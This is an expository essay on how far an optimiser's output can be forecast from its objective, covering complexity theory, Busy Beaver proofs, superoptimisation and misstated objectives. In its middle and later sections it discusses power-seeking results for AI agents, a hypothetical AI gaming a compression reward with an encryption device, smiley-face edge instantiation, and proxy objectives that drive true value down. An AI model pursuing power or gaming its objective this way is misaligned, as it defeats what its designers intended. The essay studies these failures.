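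The last line of the table is Papadimitriou's result from *On the complexity of unique solutions* (1984). The class Pᴺᴾ contains every question that a computer could settle quickly if it had an oracle, an imaginary helper that answers any NP question in one step. *Complexity of Unambiguous Problems in $\Sigma^P_2$* (2025) identifies the question of whether the shortest tour is unique as the first problem proved complete for this class, and describes how to begin answering it with the oracle.

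Suppose all distances are whole numbers of kilometres and no tour is longer than a million. The first question is whether there is a tour of at most 500,000 kilometres, and each answer halves the remaining range. About twenty questions are enough to find the shortest length. One more question, whether two different tours have that length, is enough to determine whether the shortest tour is unique, because a computer could quickly check such a pair if given one.

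The harder half of Papadimitriou's theorem proves the converse, that every question a computer could settle quickly with the oracle's help can be translated into whether some shortest tour is unique. A quick general test for uniqueness would therefore also answer every question in NP quickly, and nobody knows a method that does. *Uniqueness in quadratic and hyperbolic 0-1 programming problems* (2013) notes that Papadimitriou proved the same for integer programs and for the knapsack problem, the problem of loading the van.

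These theorems concern the hardest cases, and many others are easy. If a van's capacity is a modest whole number, a program can add the items one at a time and record, for every capacity up to the limit, the best value and the number of loads that reach it. A thousand items and a capacity of 10,000 need about ten million entries, which is little work for a computer. The hard loading problems have many items and very large numbers. For those, finding out whether only one load reaches the best value may not be much faster than solving the problem, even for someone who knows the objective, every item and the capacity.

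### When the objective is only partly known

A forecaster may also know what the planner can bring about but not how its objective scores each result. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, propose counting how many versions of an objective lead to each kind of choice. They build on a 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues, which showed that when the planner can observe everything, most scoring rules have an optimal plan that keeps the planner alive or keeps its options open.

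Their main example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. The forecaster knows that the objective gives these three outcomes the scores 10, 5 and 0, but doesn't know which outcome gets which score, so there are six possible assignments.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
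| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

The planner goes right in four of the six versions. The exact outcome is uncertain because each possible outcome occurs in two versions, but the property "the player avoids the ghost" holds in four of the six.

The proof of the general theorem works by swapping scores. For example, the planner goes to the ghost when the ghost, cherry and apple score 10, 5 and 0. Swapping the ghost's score with the cherry's gives 5, 10, 0, which sends the planner to the cherry. Swapping the ghost's score with the apple's instead gives 0, 5, 10, which sends it to the apple. Applying each swap to both ghost versions produces four different fruit versions, so there are at least twice as many fruit versions as ghost versions.

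Turner and Tadepalli prove this for any number of swaps, n. The swaps must turn each version that favours the smaller group of outcomes into n versions that favour the larger group. These new versions must all be different, and all must be among the objectives under consideration. Then, among all the rearrangements of any one objective, those that favour the larger group outnumber those that favour the smaller by at least n to one. Versions that favour neither group are not counted.

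The same argument applies to the first move in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player can go down, left, right or up, or jump. If a planner takes the action with the highest score, the versions of the objective that lead it to do something other than go down outnumber the rest by at least four to one. The theorem also holds for some programs that don't maximise, such as one that picks an outcome at random. It doesn't hold for a program that heads for the ghost whatever its objective, because no swap changes what that program does.

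Turner and Tadepalli describe choosing the larger group as seeking power, because a player who stays alive keeps more options. They take the result as a warning about trained AI agents, but add that training an agent on a reward doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue it. This complication doesn't arise for a planner whose objective is written in its code, so the count applies to it more directly.

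The count depends on how the forecaster divides up the outcomes. If the objective can't score a cherry differently from an apple, there are only two outcomes, ghost and fruit, and each is best in half of the versions. The forecaster therefore has to know which differences can affect the score, which is a fact about the planner that can't be found by counting.

A more serious objection is that "most versions" doesn't imply "probably". The theorem counts rearrangements, and the count gives a probability only if the objective's author was equally likely to write any of them. People don't choose objectives that way, and a forecaster who knows the author's purpose can predict the planner's move better than one who has only the count. Someone who wants Pac-Man to survive will give the ghost the lowest score, which leaves two versions, and the planner goes right in both. Someone who wants to test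 the death animation will give the ghost the highest score, and the planner goes left.

A small calculation shows when the count still helps. Suppose the author is at most r times as likely to write any version that favours the smaller group as any of the n versions that the swaps make from it. Leaving ties aside, the probability that the planner chooses from the larger group is then at least

n / (n + r).

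With two swaps and r equal to 10, this guarantees only a one-in-six chance that Pac-Man avoids the ghost. If 999 other outcomes replace the two fruits, the guaranteed chance rises to about 99 per cent under the same bias. A large enough imbalance between the groups can therefore outweigh a moderate bias in how people write objectives.

However, the bias may be very large. Most ways of shuffling the scores of a thousand outcomes produce an objective that no one would write, and r can then be so large that the guarantee is useless. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem lets the forecaster count only a restricted set of objectives, as long as the swaps stay inside it. But if every objective in the set gives the ghost the top score, each swap produces an objective outside the set, and the theorem doesn't apply.

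## Candidate sets without a limit

The van has ten possible loads, and Pac-Man can go left or right. A planner that writes programs or plans a year's work can usually make any candidate longer, so its candidate set may be infinite, or finite but far too large for a person to look through. Karnofsky's loop can then fail to return anything, or return something that nobody could have foreseen. These outcomes have different causes and need separate treatment.

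### When there is no best candidate

Suppose a user asks a planner to name the largest number. The planner will always reach a larger number later in its search, so the loop keeps replacing the best number found so far and never stops. The argmax is empty, so the formula for the output doesn't give one.

The philosopher John Pollock made the same point in 1983 with a puzzle that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces. A bottle of EverBetter Wine goes on improving for ever, and its owner must decide when to drink it. On any given day it would be better to wait, but an owner who always waits never drinks the wine.

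A finite set of candidates always has an optimum, as long as it isn't empty. An infinite set can have one too. For example, ordinary wine has a best day for opening it, even though its owner could wait for ever. The standard guarantee for infinite sets is the extreme value theorem, which applies when each candidate can be described by the same fixed number of quantities. It says that an optimum exists if the set is non-empty, bounded and closed, and the score is continuous. "Bounded" means that no quantity can grow beyond some limit. "Closed" means that the set includes its own edges, as "at most 10" does and "less than 10" doesn't. "Continuous" means that the score has no sudden jumps.

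A water tank shows what each condition does. The score is the number of litres in the tank after filling.

| Amounts allowed | What the world model predicts | Best amount | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| any amount | the tank holds it | none | bounded |
| less than 10 litres | the tank holds it | none | closed |
| at most 10 litres | the tank bursts at exactly 10 and loses everything | none | continuous |
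| at most 10 litres | the tank holds it | 10 litres | |

The objective is the same in every row, but the third row has no optimum because of the world model's prediction about the tank. A forecaster therefore has to check both the objective and the world model before assuming that there is a best answer.

Programmers usually avoid an endless search by capping it. If the planner can consider only the first 1,000 days, it picks day 1,000 for drinking the EverBetter Wine, and with a cap of 2,000 days it picks day 2,000. However slowly the wine improves, the last permitted day is the best as long as each day is better than the one before. A forecaster who knows the cap can therefore predict the day knowing only that the objective always rises with waiting. Without the cap, even the full formula for the wine's quality isn't enough to predict it.

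Accepting a near-best answer helps only if the scores have an upper bound. Suppose the wine's quality on day t is 100 − 100/t, which approaches 100 but never reaches it. Every day from the hundredth onwards is within one point of 100, so a user who accepts that tolerance can predict the quality to within a point, but not which day will be chosen. If the quality is t, it grows without limit, so no day is near-best.

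Pollock later argued in *Against Optimality* that planning in the real world is usually like this. The paper describes an office robot that has to deliver a document to one of two offices. If delivery to office 1 is worth 10 points and delivery to office 2 is worth 8, delivering to office 1 looks better. But if recharging the battery is worth 5, delivering to office 2 and then recharging scores 13, which beats delivering to office 1 alone. Delivering to office 1 and then recharging scores 15, and a plan with another useful errand would score higher still. Pollock concludes that optimality makes sense only relative to a set of alternatives, and that outside "toy problems" nothing picks out a set with a best member.

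The obvious reply is that the robot will run out of time. Pollock considers a version of this reply that uses universal plans, which cover everything an agent will do for the rest of its existence and so leave no room for another errand. He finds it plausible to compare such plans by their expected value, but thinks no real agent could find the best one. An agent that could distinguish only 300 yes-or-no facts about its surroundings would need instructions for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. That is a good reason to give up looking for the best plan, but one still exists if the agent has a finite life and a finite number of possible actions.

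Pollock himself proposes that an agent should keep a master plan and, for as long as it goes on reasoning, adopt any change that raises the plan's expected value. Such an agent always has a plan to act on. A forecaster would have to know which changes the agent had considered by the time it acted, so much of its behaviour could not be predicted from its values alone.

### An optimum that no method always finds

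An optimum can also exist when no general method can find it. In *There Cannot be any Algorithm for Integer Programming with Quadratic Constraints*, Jeroslow (1973) studied problems whose variables must be whole numbers and whose constraints may contain squares of those variables. He showed that no computer program, however long it runs, can calculate the best score for every such problem.

The result depends on the answer to David Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900. Hilbert asked for a procedure that would determine whether any given polynomial equation, such as x³ + y³ + z³ = 42, has a solution in integers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson had done much of the work on it.

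It takes only a few lines to turn Hilbert's question into an optimisation problem. Move everything in the equation to one side, so that it reads p(x, y, z) = 0. Add a switch s that can be 0 or 1, and ask the planner to

maximise s, subject to s · p(x, y, z) = 0.

The constraint always holds when the switch is 0, but when the switch is 1 it holds only if x, y and z solve the equation. The best score is therefore 1 if the equation has a solution and 0 if it doesn't, so a program that could always calculate the best score could also answer Hilbert's question.

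Higher powers and products are no obstacle, because squares can do their work. A new variable u with the constraint u = x² turns x³ into x times u, and any product of two variables follows from

2xu = (x + u)² − x² − u².

Repeating these steps reduces every polynomial to sums and squares. The rule that s is 0 or 1 can also be written this way, as s² = s.

Unlike the wine example, this problem always has an optimum, since there are only two possible scores and 0 is always available. The difficulty for the planner is knowing when to stop. If it tries the whole numbers in order of size, it will eventually reach a solution if there is one. If there is none, it will search for ever, because failing to find a solution so far never proves that none exists. Mathematicians looked for a solution to the equation with 42 for decades before Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found one in 2019, using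 three 17-digit numbers. Until then, the search had produced the same results as it would have if no solution existed. Branch and bound is no more reliable here, because with unlimited whole numbers the splitting may never end.

Jeroslow's theorem covers the class as a whole, and many problems in it are easy. Limiting the size of the variables also makes the candidate set finite, so a program could in principle check every candidate. Sometimes such a limit can be proved from the problem itself. *Mixed-integer quadratic programming is in NP* (Del Pia, Dey and Molinaro, 2017) proves one for problems with squares in the objective but only linear constraints. If any candidate reaches a given target score, then so does one whose number of digits grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length, so larger candidates can be ignored. The problem is therefore still hard when the squares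 are in the objective instead of the constraints, but a program can always solve it.

Even determining whether a solution exists can be hard. According to *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function* (2020), deciding whether a quadratic function has a local minimum (a point that no nearby point improves on) over an unbounded region with flat sides is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

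### A finite contest with a one-line objective

The wine's day was predictable from the cap because the score rose with the quantity the programmer had capped. The largest number would also be predictable if the planner had to write it in at most ten digits, since it would write ten nines. But suppose the planner may instead submit a small program, scored by the number of steps it takes before it stops. Knowing the limit on the program's size then helps very little in predicting the score.

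Tibor Radó introduced a contest of this sort, the Busy Beaver game, in 1962. The contestants are Turing machines, very simple computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. Each machine works on an endless tape of cells that hold 0 or 1, and is always in one of n states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table lists the symbol to write, the direction to move by one cell, and the next state. The machine halts if it reaches an empty entry in the table. All machines start on a tape of zeros, and the winner is the one that runs longest before halting. S(n) is the number of steps it takes.

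A five-state machine has ten entries in its table. Each entry can hold any of 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 instructions or stay empty, which gives 21 possibilities and

21¹⁰ = 16,679,880,978,201

machines in all. The set is finite, so there is certainly a best score.

Karnofsky's loop would still get stuck if it simply ran each machine until it halted, because many never do. To find S(n), someone has to prove that each of these machines never halts. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó called the four-state problem "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady, who later solved it, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value for five.

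*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022 proved Brady wrong. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The collaboration proved that no five-state machine that halts runs longer. A contributor known as mxdys released the proof in the spring of 2024.

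The program first cuts down the list of machines. It starts with an empty table, runs the machine, and fills in an entry only when the machine reaches it. If the first instruction is to write a zero, move right and stay in the same state, the machine will keep moving right for ever and never use the other nine entries. One argument therefore rules out all 21⁹ tables that begin this way, about 794 billion. The program also treats machines as identical if they differ only in the names of their states. After these reductions, 181,385,789 machines remain.

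Programs called deciders then settle nearly all of them. Most deciders search for a collection of situations, each consisting of a tape, a position and a state, that includes the starting situation and contains none in which the machine halts. If no step leads out of the collection, the machine never halts. No decider can work for every machine, so the collaborators wrote many, and 13 machines still needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) is devoted to proving that another never halts.

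The collaborators wrote the proof for Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), contributors finished translating the proof for a second checker, Lean, in July 2026.

The exact answer to this problem could be predicted before it was proved. By 2020, no one had found a better machine than Marxen and Buntrock's in three decades, which had led the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to conjecture that none existed. He was right, but for 35 years no one could rule out a better machine.

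Radó's original contest also counted the 1s left on the tape. Under that objective, at least two five-state machines reach the winning score of 4,098. One is Marxen and Buntrock's and the other halts after 11,798,826 steps, so choosing between them would require a tie rule.

### Six states and beyond

With six states, surprises have been much larger. The record in 2010 was a number of 36,535 digits. Later records need a notation for towers of powers, in which 10↑↑3 means 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, a tower of three tens. By the end of May 2022 the record was a tower of more than fifteen tens. Quanta Magazine (2025) tells how a single contributor beat this in June 2025 and then broke the new record nine days later. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a reference page for the contest, the first of these records was a tower of about eleven million tens, and the latest is

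S(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10.

This is read from right to left, starting with a tower slightly more than eight tens high. The value of that tower is the height of a second tower, whose value is the height of a third. Extrapolating from earlier records would have been useless for predicting this score, even more so than for the longest chess wins.

The same page lists 608 six-state machines, not counting equivalent ones, that nobody had settled by 30 October 2026. The total was 797 a month earlier, and AI programs helped to settle many of those removed since. Some of the rest may remain unsettled for a very long time. One, known as Antihydra, in effect starts from 8 and keeps multiplying by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Treating the sequence as random makes the chance of this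 extremely small, but that doesn't prove that the machine never halts, and the question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard problem about a similar sequence. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they know how such predictions have turned out.

No program can forecast the scores for every n, even if the forecast only has to be an upper bound. Suppose a program could calculate, for every n, a number f(n) at least as large as S(n). Then we could find out whether any given machine halts. We would count its states, calculate f(n), and run the machine for that many steps. If it hadn't halted by then, it never would, because no machine of its size that halts runs for longer. But Turing proved that no program can settle this question for every machine. So no program can calculate such an f, and S eventually overtakes every function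 that a computer can calculate.

Each single value is still computable. A program that only prints the number S(6) would be correct, though nobody may be able to tell which program that is. Blanchard and colleagues report that mathematicians have built a 748-state machine that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, they aren't strong enough to prove the value of S(748), even though the candidate set is finite and anyone can understand the objective.

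### Short programs that nobody had thought of

Practical searches are seldom this extreme. More often, a computer can go through the whole list and people can check the answer, but nobody could go through the list by hand. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a program that finds the shortest way to compute a given function in machine language. It tries every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on, and stops at the first one that computes the function.

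Massalin's main example is the function signum, which gives 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Most programmers would compare the number with zero and jump to a different instruction depending on the result. On the Motorola 68020 processor this takes eight instructions, or six with some cleverness. The superoptimiser found a four-instruction version with no comparisons or jumps.

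The program relies on the carry, a bit that the processor sets to 1 when a sum overflows or a subtraction borrows. It keeps the input in one register, or storage slot, and builds the answer in another.

1. Double the input. The carry is now 1 if the input was negative.
2. Subtract the answer register and the carry from the answer register. Whatever it held before, it now holds −1 if the carry was 1, and otherwise 0.
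3. Negate the doubled input, taking the carry into account. The carry is now 1 unless the input was zero.
4. Double the answer register and add the carry.

| Input | Answer register after step 2 | Carry after step 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | −1 | 1 | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| zero | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| positive | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The table shows that the program works, but programmers with the same objective and the same manual didn't find it and wrote six or eight instructions instead. On another processor, the Intel 8086, three instructions are enough. The function and the goal of a short program are the same, but the candidate set is different.

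Massalin's superoptimiser first compared each candidate with the original function by expressing both as logical formulas. This was reliable, but it tested only about 40 programs a second and could not search beyond three instructions in reasonable time. The later version ran each candidate on chosen inputs. For signum these were −1,000, 0 and 456, followed by every number from −1,024 to 1,024. Most wrong programs failed at once, and the rate rose to 50,000 programs a second. The superoptimiser also skipped any program containing a sequence of instructions that a shorter sequence could replace, since such a program can't be the shortest.

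Passing these tests doesn't prove that a program is correct for every input. Massalin checked the surviving programs by hand, which was practical because they were so short, and had yet to find a wrong one. The guarantee that no shorter program exists is more reliable, because a correct program passes every test and the search had already tried or ruled out all the shorter ones. Search time was a more serious limit, since finding programs of twelve instructions took several hours on the computers of the time and each extra instruction multiplied the work.

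The outputs became somewhat less surprising with experience. Massalin noticed that the same tricks recurred, such as the first two steps above, which also appear in a program for absolute values. A programmer who had studied a few dozen results could probably have guessed parts of the next one. The difficulty of predicting an output therefore depends partly on the forecaster, and can change even if the optimiser stays the same.

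Enthusiasts now run much larger searches of this kind, many of them on Fractran, a language in which a program is a list of fractions. The computer multiplies a whole number by the first fraction on the list that gives another whole number, repeats this with the result, and halts when no fraction works. BusyBeaverWiki gives 31,957,632 steps as the tentative record for programs of size 21, which contributors proved in March 2026 with the help of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. A contributor finished listing the programs of size 24 in September 2026, according to that month's issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026). Settling whether these programs halt was evidently harder than listing them, as the first pass left 6,733,785 unsettled. Further work reduced these to 231,432, or to 10,838 if one accepts deciders written by AI.

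### Whether a domain is rich

Writers on advanced AI use "rich" to describe domains in which people can't foresee the best options. A domain is rich, relative to a given person, to the extent that its options are too many and too irregular for that person to find all the best ones, and its known rules give no easy way to prove that a particular event or goal is out of reach.

The claim that a capable planner will surprise us because its domain is rich can be circular. If the only evidence of richness is that we can't find the domain's best options, the premise comes close to restating the conclusion. To be useful in a forecast, a judgement of richness has to rest on something people can examine before the planner runs.

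The number of candidates is easy to examine, but it isn't enough to tell whether the output can be predicted. Pollock gives a counterexample. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with its own button, and a player has 300 turns. Pushing a button costs $2 and may remove its block, which pays $100. On average, half the blocks are greasy. A push always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only one time in ten. Between turns, the player can pay $1 to see which blocks are left. Pollock calculates that a planner that tracks everything the player might know would have to handle more than 10⁷⁴³ possible states of knowledge, and none of the planning programs he surveyed could solve the problem. Everyone he asked quickly found the solution, which is to push each button once and never pay to look.

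A first push on a block succeeds 55 per cent of the time, so it is worth $55 − $2 = $53 on average. A block that survives a push must be greasy, so a further push is worth at most $10 − $2 = $8. There are exactly enough turns to push each block once, so any second push would replace a more valuable first push. The candidate set is enormous, but it is so regular that this one comparison lets a forecaster be certain of the whole plan except the order of the pushes, which doesn't affect the score.

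This gives the definition some content that doesn't depend on the planner's output. A forecaster can look for a bound or a pattern of this kind, and can also write down predictions on smaller problems from the same domain and check them. However, a verdict that a problem isn't rich is more secure than a verdict that it is. One short proof can show that a problem isn't rich for people who understand the proof, while the opposite verdict usually means only that nobody has found such a proof yet. The contest for five-state machines would have counted as rich in 1990, at least by the second condition, but a limit on its score was proved in 2024. In a few cases the irregularity itself has been proved. No computable function bounds the Busy Beaver scores, so a forecaster can know in advance that nobody will find a general rule for them.

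The definition also refers to domains when it should include the objective. If the same 16.7 trillion five-state machines are searched for the one that halts soonest, any machine whose first entry is empty is optimal, because it halts at the first step and none can halt earlier. The best score and what the winners have in common are both obvious, although about 794 billion machines tie.

### Adding candidates

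People often make a planner more capable by letting it consider more options. This can't lower the best score if the world model M and the objective U stay the same. Suppose the old candidate set A and a larger set A′ that contains it both have an optimum. Any optimum a* of A is also in A′, so the best score in A′ is at least U(M(a*)), the old best.

Nothing similar holds for the rest of the output. Suppose the van's owner gets a fifth item, E, which weighs 10 and is worth 95. E fills the van by itself, so the only new load is {E}.

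| | Without E | With E |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 90 | 95 |
| Load returned | {B, D} or {C, D} | {E} |
| Number of items | 2 | 1 |
| Weight | 7 or 9 | 10 |
| Is D on board? | certainly | certainly not |

The score rises by 5, and none of the items previously on board remain. D had been the safest prediction about the load, with a margin of 10 points, but that margin applied only to loads on the old list. Any other feature of the output could be lost in the same way, if a new candidate without it scores higher than everything on the old list. How often authors overlook such candidates depends on how they write objectives.

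A forecaster can still predict that the new output will be either a newly added candidate or one of the old optima. An old candidate that scored below the best can't win now, because the candidates that beat it are still available. So if someone can prove that every addition scores below the old best, the old forecast still holds in full.

Sometimes the objective provides that proof. Once Massalin's search has found a four-instruction signum program, raising the limit to twelve instructions adds a vast number of candidates but doesn't change the answer, because the objective is to find the shortest program and all the new candidates are longer. Adding a new type of instruction could change the answer, since it might allow a three-instruction program. With the EverBetter Wine, every extension of the cap changes the answer, but the forecaster knows what the new answer will be.

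## Objectives that are incomplete or misstated

A new candidate can make a forecast wrong even when the forecaster reads the objective correctly. The person who wrote the objective can also go wrong because the optimiser maximises what they wrote, which may differ from what they want.

In *The Diet Problem* (1990), George Dantzig recalled letting a computer plan his meals after his doctor told him to lose weight in the early 1950s. Dantzig had invented the simplex method, an exact search for linear problems. The computer could combine more than 500 foods, within a limit of 1,500 calories a day. Dantzig wanted to avoid going hungry, so he made fullness the objective and measured it by the weight of the food minus the weight of its water.

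The first menu was odd but possible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data gave the water content of vinegar as zero, so all of it counted as solid food. He took vinegar off the list, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. His doctor told him that the nutritional requirements had no limit on salt because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a maximum of three cubes. The next menu included two pounds of bran a day and, once he had limited bran, the one after that included two pounds of molasses.

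An objective is misstated when it scores something wrongly, as Dantzig's did with vinegar. It is incomplete when it leaves out something its author cares about, as his did with salt. Nobody would have predicted the vinegar from Dantzig's purpose, but someone who searched his data for foods with a lot of "solid" weight and few calories might well have.

### An option outside the survey

U(a) is the score of candidate a, with the world model omitted for brevity, and W(a) is what a is really worth to the author. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a mistake that arises as follows.

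1. The author surveys some of the candidates and finds that a₁ has the highest score among them.
2. The author sees that a₁ is good, meaning that W(a₁) is higher than the value of doing nothing.
3. The author infers that the planner will return a₁.
4. The full candidate set contains a₀, which the author didn't consider, and U(a₀) is higher than U(a₁).
5. W(a₀) is much lower than W(a₁), or a₀ is outright harmful.

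The inference is wrong because the survey compares a₁ only with the candidates the author thought of, while the planner compares it with every candidate. If there is no a₀, the author's forecast is correct. If a₀ exists but is good, the author is pleasantly surprised, as programmers were when Massalin's search found a four-instruction program for signum. The last condition also needs a small correction. A third candidate may outscore both a₀ and a₁, so the harm depends on the true value of whatever the planner returns.

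Arbital's example is a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. He proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing its sensory data, and he expected this to lead it to science and art. During the questions afterwards, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would score higher by building a device that encrypts a long row of ones and later reveals the key. The AI can't compress the encrypted row at first because it looks random, but the key lets it compress the row to almost nothing. The gain is enormous, and the device can repeat the process many times.

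Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* offers some guesses about why authors overlook such options. One is that people search only for options they would like themselves, so someone with a stuck jar doesn't think of dynamite. The article raises the objection that chess players do look for their opponent's best moves, and suggests in reply that they may have to make a deliberate effort to see the board from the other side. A simpler guess is that authors show that a₁ raises the score and forget to ask whether anything else raises it more. The article's evidence is a few researchers' proposals, which show that the mistake happens but not how common it is.

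### Optima at the edge

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard once suggested making people happy by giving AIs the goal of making humans smile. The AIs could learn this goal from pictures of smiling people. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky recounts replying that the AI would instead fill all the space it could reach with microscopic smiley faces.

If each face takes an amount m of matter and the supply is M, the planner can make M/m faces. This number is highest when m is as small as the definition of a face allows. Yudkowsky credits Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, with the general point that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values.

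Edge instantiation is the claim that optima tend to lie at the extremes of the candidate set, so authors who picture typical cases will tend to miss them. This is stronger than the claim that an author can overlook a maximum, which could lie anywhere in the set. Edge instantiation also goes beyond ambiguity. If a planner picked at random among the things that fit the word "smile", the result might be unusual but could equally be an ordinary face, whereas a planner that maximises the number of faces will always choose tiny ones.

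A forecaster can use the tendency. Before his own diet, Dantzig had tested the simplex method on a problem by the economist George Stigler, who wanted the cheapest diet that met nine nutritional requirements from a list of 77 foods. The simplex method returns a corner of the candidate set, and in this problem a corner has no more foods than there are requirements. Anyone who knew the method could therefore have predicted that the diet would contain at most nine foods, before nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 person-days finding it.

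An author can also knowingly leave something out of an objective, as Stigler did. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes his explanation that dieticians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much as his because they allowed for taste, variety and the prestige of various foods, which his objective ignored. Stigler wrote that nobody recommended his diet to anyone, so its dullness surprised nobody.

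Russell's remark describes a tendency with clear exceptions. The objective favours an extreme value for a free quantity only if that value raises the score. The van problem doesn't constrain the van's colour, but repainting the van wouldn't raise the score, so the tie rule decides the colour. An objective can also peak at an intermediate value, as the quality of an ordinary wine does, in which case the optimum is not at an extreme.

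### Ten hours for two tasks

Suppose someone has 10 hours to divide between two tasks, spending x hours on the first and y on the second. The true value of the work is √x + √y, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. The best division is 5 hours on each, which gives a value of 2√5, or about 4.47.

If the author forgets the second task, the objective is √x. Time spent on the second task then adds nothing to the objective, so the planner sets x to 10 and y to 0, and the true value falls to √10, or about 3.16.

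With natural logarithms in place of square roots, the true value is ln x + ln y. The same omission can then lower this value by any amount, because ln y falls without limit as y approaches 0. The table shows the true value when a rule makes the planner spend a minimum time on the second task.

| Minimum for the second task | True value with square roots | True value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|
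| 5 hours | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 1 hour | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 1 minute | 3.29 | −1.79 |
| 1 second | 3.18 | −5.89 |
| none | 3.16 | falls without limit |

The planner gives the second task exactly the minimum in every row, so a forecaster who knows the objective, the hours and the minimum can predict the exact output regardless of how ties are broken. The omission makes the output worse but no harder to predict from the objective, and only forecasters who rely on what the author intended would be misled.

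### When an omission must be costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about omissions of this kind. They describe the world by a set of attributes, and the objective's author wants more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so once these are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum level. The planner's objective is a proxy for what the author wants. It rises with every attribute it includes, but it omits at least one.

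Their first theorem is that if the planner settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the planner could lower an omitted attribute a little further without reducing the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

That alone needn't be a disaster, and the main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. For each level of true value u, there is a set of states that the resources allow and that are worth at least u, ignoring the floors. If this set is closed and bounded for every u, then for any u, however low, optimising any such proxy leaves the author with u or less, provided that the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set is not closed and bounded for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that the planner can push as high as it will go while the true value keeps returning to u or more.

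The proof of the first half starts from a state with the highest proxy score among those worth at least u. Such a state exists because the set is closed and bounded. If the floor leaves room, the planner can lower an omitted attribute and raise an included one. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least u, so the planner's final state must be worth less than u.

The logarithmic version of the two tasks meets both conditions. Neither task can be worth more than ln 10, about 2.30, so if the total is at least u, neither can be worth less than u − 2.30. The set is therefore bounded, and ln y falls without limit as y approaches zero. With square roots, the second task can't be worth less than zero, so the loss can't exceed about 1.31.

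Other changes to the square-root example remove most or all of the harm.

| Change | What the planner does | True value |
|---|---|---|
| An hour is worth the same on either task, so the true value is x + y | gives all 10 hours to the first | 10, the maximum |
| A contract guarantees the second task 4 hours | gives the first 6 | 4.45 out of 4.47 |
| Work on the first task advances the second equally, so both are worth √x | gives all 10 hours to the first | 6.32, the maximum |
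| The second task has its own 10 hours | gives the first its full 10 hours and leaves the second to the tie rule | between 3.16 and 6.32 |

In the first row, the omission does no harm because the two tasks are perfect substitutes. Without floors, the set of states worth at least u would be unbounded, because gains on one task could offset losses on the other without limit. The last two rows violate the assumption that the attributes compete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that diminishing returns are enough to bound the set, under some further conditions on how values and costs add up. Since returns diminish in many activities, the floor is often the condition to check first.

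The paper's example is a website that ranks posts. The true value is the sum of advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. As the planner gradually optimises any two of them, the true value ends up lower than it started. However, the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing an attribute below zero frees no resources. If the proxy is the sum of two attributes, the planner stops with those two at 7.07 each and the others at zero. The total is then 14.1 instead of the possible 20, a limited loss rather than the unlimited one in the theorem.

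Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is for the planner to hold every omitted attribute at its starting level, so that any gain on a suitably written proxy is a true gain. This is hard to do when the proxy's author can't list what was omitted. The second is for the author to keep revising the proxy. If the planner may waste resources, the only safe course in the worst case is to switch it off at once. If it wastes nothing and moves slowly enough, the author can ensure steady improvement by including in the proxy whichever attributes currently gain most from extra resources.

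Using both remedies together leads to the true optimum. In each round, the author includes only the attributes that gain most and least from extra resources, and the planner leaves the rest alone. Suppose three tasks share 12 hours, starting with 9, 2 and 1, and each task's value is the square root of the hours it gets.

| Round | Tasks in the objective | Hours afterwards | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
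| start | | 9, 2, 1 | 5.41 |
| 1 | first and third | 5, 2, 5 | 5.89 |
| 2 | first and second | 3.5, 3.5, 5 | 5.98 |

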